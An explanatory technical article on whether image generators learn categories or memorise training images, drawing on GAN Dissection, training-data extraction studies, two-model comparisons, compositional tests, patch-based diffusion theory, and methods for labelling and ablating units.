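# What the internal units of an image generator can show about learned and memorised concepts

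## What do learning a category and memorising images mean?

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures resembling the ones it was trained on. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a generator trained on outdoor photographs of churches. Some of its pictures show a church with a tree beside it. We can't tell from such a picture alone whether the generator learned enough about trees in general to draw one that was never photographed, or whether it copied the tree, perhaps along with the church and the sky behind it, from a training photograph.

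Researchers can also look inside the network and find single components that respond where the picture shows a tree, and sets of components that make the trees vanish when switched off. Deciding whether such a component is the generator's knowledge of trees requires defining "learning a category" and "memorising", and distinguishing several claims that sound alike.

### Generators, layers and units

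In the notation of Bau and colleagues, a generator is a function $G$ that takes a vector of random numbers $z$, drawn afresh for each picture, and returns an image $x$. It does this through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The network can be split at any layer into two functions. The first, $h$, computes the layer's activations $r = h(z)$, which are the numbers the layer outputs for that particular picture. The second, $f$, represents the remaining layers, which turn those activations into the picture $x = f(r)$.

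In the church generator, the activations at a layer form a stack of small grids, each a coarse map of the picture with one number per location. Bau and colleagues treat each grid, or channel, as a unit. A unit for trees, if there is one, has high values in the cells where a tree will appear and low values elsewhere. Some layers have no such grids, and a unit in those layers is a single neuron. This section uses "unit" for both, since a researcher can read and overwrite the activation of either.

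The church generator is half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. The generator makes images, the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, and the generator's weights change so that the discriminator fails more often. Bau and colleagues examine the generator because it must represent everything needed to approximate the training distribution, while the discriminator only has to capture what separates real images from fake ones. Their church generator takes no instructions, so only the random vector determines which church appears and whether it has a tree.

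Diffusion models, which have largely displaced GANs, work differently. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe them simply as image denoisers. Training takes a clean image $x$ and mixes in random noise $\varepsilon$ to give

$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $a_t$ falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise) as the time step $t$ grows. The network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the procedure starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again, removing a portion each time.

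Many diffusion models also take a text prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a set of vectors that guides every denoising step. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) explains that in most such models the text affects the picture only through cross-attention layers, where each part of the emerging image draws on the prompt's vectors. The paper studies neurons in those layers. Each neuron takes a value for each piece of the prompt, while a channel in the church GAN takes a value for each place in the picture. So "a unit for trees" can mean a channel that marks where the trees are or a neuron that responds to a request for them.

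### What counts as memorising an image

The strictest sense is verbatim memorisation: the model reproduces a training image almost pixel for pixel. "Almost" needs a number. Nasr and colleagues call a training image $x$ extractable if some efficient procedure, which does not receive $x$ as input, gets an image $\hat{x}$ out of the model with $\ell(x,\hat{x}) \le \delta$. Here $\delta$ is a threshold, and $\ell$ is normally the root-mean-square difference between the pixels of two images $a$ and $b$ with $d$ values each:

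$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

They count $x$ as memorised if it is extractable and at most $k$ training images lie within $\delta$ of it. They include the limit $k$ because it is less surprising when a model reproduces an image whose copies make up a large share of its training set.

This definition is deliberately narrow. When prompted for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image diffusion model, produces a recognisable picture of him. Nasr and colleagues do not count that picture as memorised because it is far from every training image, though they add that the ability to make new pictures of a real person can also cause harm.

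Definitions also differ on how the copy must be produced. In *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), verbatim memorisation means near-identical reproduction in response to the original caption. The extraction definition allows any efficient method. An image that the model reproduces from some other input, but not from its caption, is therefore memorised only under the extraction definition.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, describes a looser kind of copying, which later work calls template memorisation. Online shops often publish the same photograph of a furnished room many times, changing only the colour of the carpet. A model trained on such a series can reproduce the room largely intact while the carpet varies. A pixel-by-pixel comparison with any single photograph understates this copying, so Webster compares only the pixels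 outside a mask covering the part that varies. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) discusses a similar family, one room with many floorings, where a prompt brings back the family rather than the particular photograph paired with its caption.

Papers differ somewhat on how much of the training image has to stay fixed. For Hintersdorf and colleagues, template memorisation preserves the image's general composition, while details at fixed positions can vary without changing its meaning. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) also includes cases where the model closely replicates only a part, such as the background or one object. If the church in the church picture is new but the tree is copied from a training photograph, the tree counts as memorised under this wider definition, even though the picture as a whole matches nothing in the training set.

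*Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) adds a separate class of memorisation for prompts that return images from some subset of the training set rather than the image each was paired with. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) uses "structural memorisation" for a systematic difference between how a model treats training images and unseen ones, whether or not it copies any. That sense matters for privacy, but it does not identify the source of the tree in a given picture. "Memorisation" here means verbatim or template copying.

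### What counts as having learned a category

Researchers usually define generalisation for a whole model rather than for one category. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) defines it as learning an underlying distribution from a finite dataset and producing novel samples. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) splits it into novelty, meaning that samples are not copies, and fidelity, meaning that they match the real data in quality and statistics. Generalisation requires both, because pure noise is novel and copies have high fidelity.

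Older work helps define what it means to learn a single category. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) ask questions such as whether a model trained on images of red spheres, yellow spheres and red cubes will ever produce a yellow cube. Their framework describes each image by a few simple features, such as shape, colour and number of objects, and compares how those features are distributed in the training set and in the output. Yellow cubes have zero probability in the training distribution, so if the model produces one, it has separated shape from colour at least well enough to recombine them.

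A working definition, then, is that a generator has learned a category if it produces new and varied instances of it in settings absent from its training images. A tree copied from a training image is not new, even if the rest of the picture is original. A generator that always draws the same tree also fails the definition, even if that tree matches no photograph. The condition on settings is the hardest to meet. A generator that only draws trees to the left of a grey stone tower, because its training photographs showed them there, may have learned that type of scene rather than the category "tree".

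Learning in this sense comes in degrees, since a generator may draw trees in summer but fail with bare ones. The settings also have to be ones the generator can draw. A model that draws only church exteriors will not put a tree in a kitchen, but that failure is little evidence about whether it has learned trees. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it does not require the generator to know that trees grow or have roots, and it does not specify how the network stores what it has learned.

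### Why one model can do both

A tree in a generated picture either closely resembles one in a training image or does not, but the same model can produce pictures of both kinds. Stable Diffusion can draw a new portrait of Obama, yet it returns a nearly identical copy of a training portrait when the prompt names Ann Graham Lotz, an example given by Nasr and colleagues. Kowalczuk and colleagues draw the corresponding distinction for cars. Removing one memorised photograph of a car should leave the model able to generate cars in general, whereas removing the concept should not.

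Marion and Wu appear to disagree, since they call memorisation and generalisation incompatible in diffusion models. Their reason lies in the training objective. With a finite training set $x_1,\dots,x_n$ there is an exact solution to the denoising task at noise level $\sigma$, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, write as

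$$f_{\text{emp}}(y) = \frac{\sum_i \mathcal{N}(y;\,x_i,\sigma^2 I)\,x_i}{\sum_i \mathcal{N}(y;\,x_i,\sigma^2 I)}.$$

The formula gives an average of the training images, weighted towards those nearest to the noisy input $y$. As the noise shrinks, almost all the weight goes to the nearest image, and the procedure ends on a training image. A diffusion model that solved its training task perfectly would therefore produce only copies of its training images.

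That argument holds for a model that has memorised everything. It leaves room for a model that has memorised some things, and Zhang and colleagues show how one set of weights can hold both. They analyse a small denoising network, $f(x) = W_2[W_1^{\top}x]_+$, where $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative numbers to zero. Their training set contains $m$ clusters that each consist of one image repeated, alongside clusters with many distinct images. They prove that the training error has a local minimum at

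$$W_1 = W_2 = \big(r_1x_1 \;\cdots\; r_mx_m \;\; W_{X_{m+1}} \;\cdots\; W_{X_K}\big).$$

The first $m$ columns are the repeated images, rescaled by the factors $r_i$. The remaining blocks store the main directions in which the well-sampled clusters vary, which let the network produce new members of those clusters. In the case of the churches, one much-reposted photograph of a tree could occupy its own column while other weights handle trees in general. This comparison is loose because the theorem concerns a two-layer network and clusters that lie well apart, which two groups of tree pictures might not. The theorem also shows only that such a mixed solution exists, but does not show that a large model arrives at it.

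Garnier-Brun and colleagues go further and treat generalisation and memorisation as two separate axes rather than two ends of one. They include an effect subtler than copying, in which a model can keep improving on unseen images while its own outputs drift unusually close to the training data. A generator may therefore copy some trees and still draw new ones, so a single tree, whether copied or new, does not show how it produces the others.

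### Five claims about one tree

Discussions of what a generator "knows" tend to run together five claims:

1. The picture contains a tree.
2. The activations at some layer carry the information that it does.
3. One unit tracks trees: over many pictures, its activation is high where there is a tree and low elsewhere.
4. That unit causes trees: forcing it off removes them, and forcing it on makes them appear.
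5. The generator produces trees beyond those in its training images.

The step from the picture to the activations is nearly free. Bau and colleagues point out that since $x = f(r)$, the activations $r$ contain everything the later layers need to make the picture, so they must contain whatever is needed to deduce that a tree is in it. This is as true of a replayed photograph as of a new scene. (In a diffusion model the argument is less direct, because the half-finished picture also passes from one step to the next.)

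Saying that a unit tracks trees is a stronger claim than saying that the units together contain information about trees, because that information could be spread over hundreds of units with none of them tracking trees in particular. A unit that tracks trees also may not cause them to appear. It might track greenery that other units produce, and silencing it would then leave every tree in place. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) accordingly describes the method of *GAN Dissection* as two separate phases, one that looks for units that encode a class and one that tests which of them trigger its rendering.

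Unit-level attribution means identifying the units that correspond to, or cause, a part of the output. A researcher can establish either relation using only the network and the pictures it makes, without looking at the training photographs. But the claim that the generator produces trees beyond its training examples is about how its outputs relate to those photographs. It is an open question how strongly evidence about units can support that claim.

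It is a mistake to infer from a tree unit alone that the generator has learned trees. Bau and colleagues come near this when they write that the classes matched by units provide "a map of what a GAN has learned about the data". This is harmless if "learned" means only that training left a matching unit behind, but if it means that the generator can draw new trees in new places, the claim needs other evidence. A generator that reassembled stored trees might also have a unit that switched them on. The same mistake is possible with the features that sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations through a large learned dictionary, extract from language models.

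It is also a mistake to infer from a failed search for a tree unit that the generator has not learned trees. In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ask whether a generator puts doors on buildings and not on trees because it has internal variables for those objects, or whether this emerges as pure pixel patterns with no explicit representation. If it were all pixel patterns, there would be no tree unit to find, but the generator could still draw new and varied trees beside churches that never existed.

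## How can copying be told from learning by looking at outputs and training data?

Researchers can test, without looking inside a generator, whether the trees it draws are new or copied from its training photographs. They can search the outputs for copies, train two models on separate sets of images and compare what they draw, or leave a combination of attributes out of the training set and then ask for it. Any inference from a unit that a generator has learned trees has to agree with the results of these tests.

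### Why a perfect diffusion model can only copy

The way diffusion models are trained gives a reason to suspect copying. Training penalises the squared error of the network's guess at the clean picture, and the guess with the smallest expected error is the average of all the candidates, weighted by probability. In the formula from Zhang and colleagues, the exact solution to the denoising task is therefore a weighted average of the training images. Given a noisy picture $y$ at noise level $\sigma$, the weight of a training image $x_i$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$.

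Suppose the training set has two pictures of 100 pixels each, one all black (every pixel 0) and one all white (every pixel 1). For this pair, the weights depend only on the noise level and the average brightness of $y$. If that average is 0.6, the weight on the white picture is $1/(1+e^{-10/\sigma^2})$. At $\sigma=10$ this is 0.525, so the best guess is a uniform mid-grey. At $\sigma=3$ it is 0.75, and at $\sigma=1$ it is 0.99995, so the best guess is almost exactly the white training picture.

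During generation the picture also moves towards each guess. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop in which a training image gets more weight as the picture approaches it, and so pulls the picture harder, until the two match. So a diffusion model can only produce original pictures by failing to reach its training objective, which raises the question of why that failure produces sensible new pictures instead of incoherent ones.

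There is no agreed answer. Marion and Wu list explanations based on limited capacity, optimisation and network architecture, and note that how these interact remains unclear. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) makes one version precise enough to test. It compares the training loss of two reference models, one that memorises and one that generalises, and proposes that the difference determines whether a real model of limited size will memorise or generalise. In experiments on synthetic and image-like data, the point where the two losses cross predicted the model size at which memorisation became dominant.

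The formula does not apply to GANs, whose generators never receive training images and learn only from the discriminator's feedback. These generators can still copy training images, as the counts below show.

### Searching for copies

The most direct test is to generate many pictures and look for near-matches in the training set. Nasr and colleagues ran the best-known search of this kind on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which was trained on 160 million images. They started with the 350,000 most-duplicated training images, because duplicates are far more likely to be memorised, and generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in total. They then picked out the captions for which at least 10 of the 500 pictures were nearly identical to each other. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so near-identical ones suggest a stored image. Finally, they compared these candidates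 with the training images.

They found 94 training images reproduced within a pixel distance of 0.15. They also inspected the top 1,000 candidates by eye and found 13 near-copies that the distance measure had missed. The paper gives the total as 109, although the two counts add up to 107. Roughly one in every 3,200 captions produced a copy, and these were the captions most likely to do so. Most of the copied images had appeared at least 100 times in the training data.

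The same procedure recovered 23 images from 1,000 captions on Imagen, a larger model that was not public. The two rates aren't quite comparable, since the Imagen search covered only the most duplicated images. A second experiment, on unusual images, recovered 3 of the 500 it tried on Imagen, all three of which appeared only once in the training set, and none of 10,000 on Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues attribute the gap to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

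A generated picture can be close to a training picture without being a copy of it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny photographs, nearly all the pairs within a strict pixel distance were blue skies or green landscapes, which look alike anyway. Nasr and colleagues therefore divided each generated picture's distance to the nearest training image by a multiple of its average distance to the 50 nearest. A generated sky is close to many training skies, so its ratio is not especially low, but a copied car has a low ratio because it is much closer to one photograph than to the others. With this measure they found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset, among about a million pictures from 16 diffusion models. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates from the training data and retraining lowered the number only to 986.

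They also ran the search on ready-made CIFAR-10 models, again generating about a million pictures from each. Five GANs yielded between 49 and 150 training images each, and two diffusion models yielded 232 and 301. Since the GANs also copied, though less, a generator like the one trained on churches needs this check too.

Later studies mostly replace pixel distance with SSCD, a network built for copy detection. It turns each image into a vector and scores two images by the similarity of their vectors. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) presents pictures that score above 0.5 as replicas of training images. Studies differ in which training images they compare against. *You Don't Need All That Attention* scores each picture against the training image that belonged to its prompt. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses the highest score against 500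 images already known to be memorised. Either comparison could miss a copy of some other training image.

Much less is known about newer models. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, using a method that needs several orders of magnitude fewer network evaluations than earlier methods. He found that template copies persist even in systems whose developers removed duplicates from the training set. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that verbatim copies have become much rarer in such systems, so it tests Stable Diffusion 2.0 only on template copies. Even in that test, many examples from the standard list of memorised prompts now score low. The 2026 experiments in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* still use Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 500 known prompts, so the best-documented copying is in a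 model several years old. Outsiders cannot run a full search for copies if a model's training set is private.

A match shows that the model copied one image, but it is little evidence of how the model draws everything else. Finding no matches is also limited evidence, because the search covers only the prompts someone tried, and the rule of 10 in 500 would miss an image that the model reproduces five times. Comparing whole pictures can also miss a copied tree in an otherwise new scene. Nasr and colleagues suggest that if their attacks had failed, this might have refuted the idea that models copy and interpolate between training images. That conclusion seems too strong, since a blend of two photographs can look very different from both.

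### Training two models on separate images

Another approach is to test whether the particular training photographs matter. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) shrank a collection of celebrity faces to 80 × 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates. They drew two non-overlapping subsets of $N$ faces, trained a network on each, and generated images from both networks starting with the same random noise.

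With $N$ between 1 and 100, each network produced near-copies of its own training faces, so the two outputs differed. At 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training faces but were distorted in places. At 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it resembled none of the faces in either subset.

The two networks shared no training photographs, so copying a photograph cannot explain their agreement. The agreement must come from the statistical properties the two subsets share, together with the architecture and training method. Removing near-duplicates is essential to this argument, because otherwise the networks could agree by copying a photograph that was in both subsets.

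The number of training images needed for this varies. Kadkhodaie and colleagues got near-identical bedrooms from subsets of 20,000 images when the pictures were only 32 × 32 pixels. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) repeated the experiment on faces with another type of diffusion model, and the outputs converged by 10,000 to 100,000 images. The outcome of a two-model comparison may also depend on how long the models have trained. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* followed Stable Diffusion v2.1 through training, and copying began once the error on held-out images started to diverge from the error on training images. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, the similarity between the model's pictures and their nearest training images doubled.

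The agreement is also incomplete. Even with 100,000 training faces, the two networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues diverged midway from some starting noise and produced images of different people. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* found that two models that agree at high noise diverge when they start close to a clean image.

Two models can agree and still be wrong, since networks with the same architecture can make the same mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues separate a model's variance, meaning how much it depends on the particular training sample, from its bias, meaning how far it stays from the true distribution however much data it gets. Comparing two models measures only the variance. They examined bias using artificial pictures for which they could work out the best possible denoiser. After training on 100,000 images of plain disks, their network still left wave-like patterns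 of noise along the edge of the disk and across the background that the ideal denoiser would have removed.

This comparison may not settle a question about trees, because it covers the model's output as a whole. Two models could agree on common scenes while each copies the few photographs of something rare in its training data. The comparison also requires training the model twice. Nasr and colleagues estimate that training one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars, so nobody is likely to train a commercial system twice just to find out whether it copies.

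### Leaving out combinations

The hardest requirement in the working definition of learning a category was that the generator should draw it in settings absent from training. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested this directly with simple shapes. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small, which makes eight combinations. The model trained on only four of them: a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one attribute. The researchers specified the attributes with a short code rather than text, so that a poor text encoder could not cause a failure.

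Three trained classifiers estimated the shape, colour and size in each generated picture, and the score was the product of the probabilities that each attribute was correct. The model learned its training combinations first. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to produce the unseen combinations that differ from a training combination in only one attribute. The small blue triangle differs from every training combination in at least two attributes, and the model drew it only around the 40th pass.

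This last ability appeared suddenly, and Okawa and colleagues explain this by the need to get every attribute right at once. If shape and size each scored 0.95 but colour scored 0.1, the product would be only 0.09, so the combination looks absent until the slowest attribute catches up. They also give a toy model of the process. If each of $n$ attributes has a probability $p$ of being learned at each step, the chance of having all of them after $t$ steps is

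$$P=\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n,$$

which rises later and more steeply as $n$ grows.

The choice of training combinations mattered a great deal. In another version, the part of the code that meant "small" appeared only with triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on added combinations either left the error in place or overwrote what the model had learned before. A search for copies might not reveal this failure to separate shape from size, because the triangles could be new in every detail.

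The results carried over only partly to real faces, where the attributes were gender, hair colour and smiling. The model again tended to start generating unseen combinations in order of their distance from the training set, but it generated one of them before it had mastered the combinations it was trained on. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the gender imbalance in the data. They also warn against applying their conclusions directly to large models.

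Success on an unseen combination is strong evidence against wholesale copying, because the training data contained no such picture. It doesn't show that the model can produce varied instances. The classifiers check shape, colour and size, so a model that stored one triangle and recoloured it could pass. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model may have an ability that standard prompts don't elicit.

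With large models, copying is hard to tell from learning in practice because it is hard to know what the training set left out. Okawa and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion v2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but struggled with pandas, changing the lighting or background instead. They suspect that the model never saw pandas in other colours. In their own experiment, about ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for a model to start changing the colour of shapes. It is hard to rule out that a collection scraped from the web contains ten pictures of a given thing.

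### New pictures made of old patches

All three tests treat copying and learning as different things, and there is a theory of diffusion models in which they partly merge. Kamb and Ganguli start from two properties of convolutional networks, which build their output from small filters. A filter sees only nearby pixels, and the network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. Such a network cannot compute the memorising formula, which weighs each training image by comparing it with the whole of $y$. They worked out the best guess it can make instead. In the notation above, the guess for the pixel at position $u$ is

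$$f(y)_u=\sum_p w_p\,p_0,\qquad w_p\propto\exp\!\big(-\|y_{\Omega_u}-p\|^2/2\sigma^2\big),$$

where $y_{\Omega_u}$ is the small patch of the noisy picture around $u$, $p$ runs over every patch of that size from anywhere in the training images, and $p_0$ is the centre pixel of $p$.

This applies the memorising formula to patches rather than whole images. Each neighbourhood comes to match a training patch, but distant neighbourhoods can match patches from different photographs. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, when the process converges, every pixel equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings.

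They illustrate this with the same kind of training set as before, one black picture and one white. The memorising formula can return only those two. A formula that works on patches of 3 × 3 pixels can return any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. These include a picture that is black on one side and white on the other, and a great many blotchy patterns. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

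The theory predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli first measured from trained networks how patch size should change during denoising. It starts large and ends at under about five pixels. They then gave the networks and their formula the same starting noise and compared the results. Across two kinds of convolutional network and four datasets of small images (digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces), the median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96, far better than for the memorising formula. Matching one network on faces required a variant of the formula in which each patch must come from the same position in a training image, presumably because eyes and mouths are always in about the same place.

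The formula even reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in denoising, each region depends on only a few pixels around it, so it can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

The theory fits less well for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other and which most modern image generators use. On 100 pictures from one such model, trained on CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ was 0.77. The memorising formula got 0.48 on the same pictures, so a formula can evidently score moderately well without correctly describing how a picture was produced. In the largest group of cases, the attention model drew a recognisable object where the theory predicted a vaguer arrangement of similar shapes and colours. In others it drew something coherent that looked little like the prediction. Kamb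 and Ganguli leave a full theory of attention to future work, and they did not test models that take text prompts.

Whether a patch mosaic counts as copying depends partly on labels. Kadkhodaie and colleagues noticed that networks trained on 100 bedroom images combined patches from those images, and they classed this as memorisation. Kamb and Ganguli call a similar process creativity. Patch size seems a better guide than either label. The generator has copied a tree if a single patch contains all of it, but a tree assembled from thousands of patches a few pixels wide is new for this purpose, because any two photographs of trees share patches that small.

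The tests above do not easily distinguish a fine mosaic from a picture made in some other way. A copy search would classify the mosaic as new. Two models that build mosaics from 100,000 photographs each would probably have almost the same small patches available, so their outputs could agree. The formula also contains nothing that stands for a tree or a leg, so new pictures alone are not evidence of an internal variable for the objects in them. Counting legs is more informative, because getting the number right depends on distant parts of the picture, and a mosaic of small patches often gets it wrong.

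## How are the units that produce an object found?

Bau and colleagues first look for units that track an object by comparing each unit's activity with where the object appears in many generated pictures. They then test whether these units cause the object by forcing groups of them off and on and measuring how much of the object disappears or appears.

### Comparing a unit with the picture

The comparison adapts *Network Dissection* (2017), a method for image classifiers that scores each unit against photographs with labelled regions. Generated pictures have no labels, so Bau and colleagues use a separate segmentation network to mark the pixels that belong to each of 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also split each object into top, bottom, left and right halves, so that a unit can match just the top of a stove.

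In the fourth layer of these generators, a unit's map is a grid of 8 × 8 cells, while the picture has 256 × 256 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Bau and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the picture, an operation called upsampling, and count the unit as "on" wherever the enlarged map exceeds a threshold. They then measure how well the "on" region matches the region that the segmentation network marked, using intersection over union (IoU):

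$$\text{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow}>t_{u,c})\vee s_c(x)\big|}.$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged map of unit $u$, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold for that unit and class $c$, and $s_c(x)$ is the region of the picture $x$ that shows the class. The numerator is the average area where $s_c(x)$ overlaps the region in which the map exceeds the threshold, and the denominator is the average area covered by at least one of the two regions. Both areas are averaged over many pictures before dividing, so a tree unit's score falls if it is active in pictures without trees.

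If the threshold is too low, the unit counts as on almost everywhere, and if it is too high, the unit counts as on only at the middle of the largest trees. Bau and colleagues pick the threshold that maximises the ratio $I/H$ on a separate set of pictures. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing whether the unit is on at a pixel reduces the uncertainty about whether the pixel shows a tree. The joint entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about the two facts together. The ratio is 0 when the two facts are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

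For example, suppose a sample contains 1,000 pixels, 200 of which show trees, and we try two thresholds for one unit.

| Threshold | Pixels where the unit is on | Of these, tree pixels | Pixels in either region | IoU | $I/H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 120 | 230 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Low | 400 | 180 | 420 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The low threshold includes more of the trees but also 220 pixels that aren't trees. The ratio $I/H$ is higher for the high threshold, so the method would use that one and give the unit an IoU of 120/230, or 0.52.

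Each unit then gets the label of the class with the highest IoU. The threshold for a match is low. *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks*, a two-page summary of the method by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, requires an IoU above 0.05 and agreement with the segmentation on more than 75% of pixels. When two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.05 means that they share less than a tenth of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises network dissection in classifiers for such low overlap, noting that even the best example units reach an IoU of only 0.30 and that few units exceed 0.04.

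The low IoU scores are partly due to the measurement. A map of 64 cells is too coarse to follow the outline of a tree, and the segmentation network itself reaches a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects. Still, an IoU of 0.06 is weak evidence that a unit represents only the object it is labelled with.

IoU itself has tested well as a measure. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a unit give a lower score when the description becomes too narrow or too broad. IoU was one of only five that passed both tests. In one example, a unit is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. IoU gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" 0.5. A measure that only checks whether the pictures that activate the unit fit the description would give both full marks.

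### Which objects have matching units

Bau and colleagues applied the method to Progressive GANs, which make realistic pictures of scenes. Each GAN was trained on one kind of scene. In the third layer of a dining room generator, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, measured over 1,000 pictures. For two regions of equal size, about half of each would lie inside the other. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter.

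That unit was one of 31, out of 512 in the same layer, that matched tables or parts of tables. In the fourth layer of a living room generator, 65 of 512 units matched sofas. So "the table unit" usually means the best-matching unit in a group. In the church generator, the best examples are a tree unit with an IoU of 0.32, a grass unit with 0.25 and a dome unit with only 0.07.

The matched objects are typical of the scenes being generated. Kitchen generators have units for stoves and cabinets, and the conference room generator has separate units for a person's head and body. Parts are more common than whole objects. The conference room units matched 12 object classes, 27 parts and 4 materials.

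The units that match objects are mainly in the middle layers of the network. In a living room generator with 14 internal layers, only two units in the first layer matched an object, and both tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. A search confined to the first or last layers would therefore miss most of the units that match objects.

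In a bedroom generator, the number of units matching objects rose as training went on. When the discriminator also received statistics about whole batches of pictures, the generator's pictures became more realistic and its units matched over 40% more types of objects, parts and materials.

The labels are only as reliable as the segmentation network, which learned from real photographs. An older generator of bedroom images made distorted pictures, and the segmentation network labelled parts of them "sky", "ground" and "building". Bau and colleagues could remove such labels by leaving out the units that were most active in unrealistic pictures.

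### Do people give the units the same names?

Bau and colleagues also checked the automatic labels against human ones for the 512 units in the fourth layer of a living room generator. For each unit, they showed online workers the pictures that activated it most, with the active patches highlighted, and asked for one or two words describing the patches. They collected five to nine answers per unit.

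For 201 of the 512 units, at least half of the answers used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The automatic method gave 154 of these 201 units a confident label, meaning an IoU above 0.05, and 104 of those labels were the same word. Most of the other 50 differed slightly, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". When a second group of workers rated the automatic labels, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 as accurate.

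The method may not have been wrong about all five rejected labels. One unit had sofas in most of its top pictures, so people called it a sofa unit. Across 1,000 pictures, it was active mostly on ceilings, so the method labelled it a ceiling unit. Oikarinen and colleagues found this same weakness in judging a unit only by its strongest activations.

People also agreed on a word for 47 units that the method could not label confidently. One of these was consistently active on the white stripes at the top and bottom of some pictures, which the segmentation network has no class for. The check covers only one layer of one generator, and it leaves out the remaining 311 units because people did not agree on a word for them. It also tests only the names, and a correctly named unit might still have no effect on the object.

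### Forcing units off and on

To test for an effect, Bau and colleagues change the activations in one layer and run the remaining layers to produce the picture. Ablation sets the chosen units' activations to zero, and insertion sets them to a high constant $k$, which depends on the class. For trees, $k$ is each unit's average activation at places where the generator draws a tree. They can make either change across the whole grid or only in some of its cells.

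If $x_i$ is the picture with a set of units $U$ forced on and $x_a$ the picture with the set forced off, the average causal effect (ACE) on class $c$ is

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)],$$

where the averages run over random vectors $z$ and locations $P$. Bau and colleagues divide this by the amount of the class in unaltered pictures, so that rare and common classes are comparable.

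Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trees cover 10% of the pixels in ordinary pictures. Forcing a set of units on raises this to 25%, and forcing it off lowers it to 4%. The raw effect is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, and dividing by 0.10 gives a normalised effect of 2.1. If doors cover only 1% of pixels, and a set of door units raises this to 2.5% when forced on and lowers it to 0.4% when forced off, the raw effect is a tenth as large but the normalised effect is still 2.1. Units that are active near trees but don't help produce them would leave the share at 10% in both cases, for an effect of zero.

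A single score can hide whether a set of units removes objects or adds them. A set that removes every tree when off but adds none when on scores (0.10 − 0)/0.10 = 1. A set that doubles the trees when on but removes none when off also scores (0.20 − 0.10)/0.10 = 1. Reporting removal and insertion separately, as the main experiments do, helps distinguish these cases.

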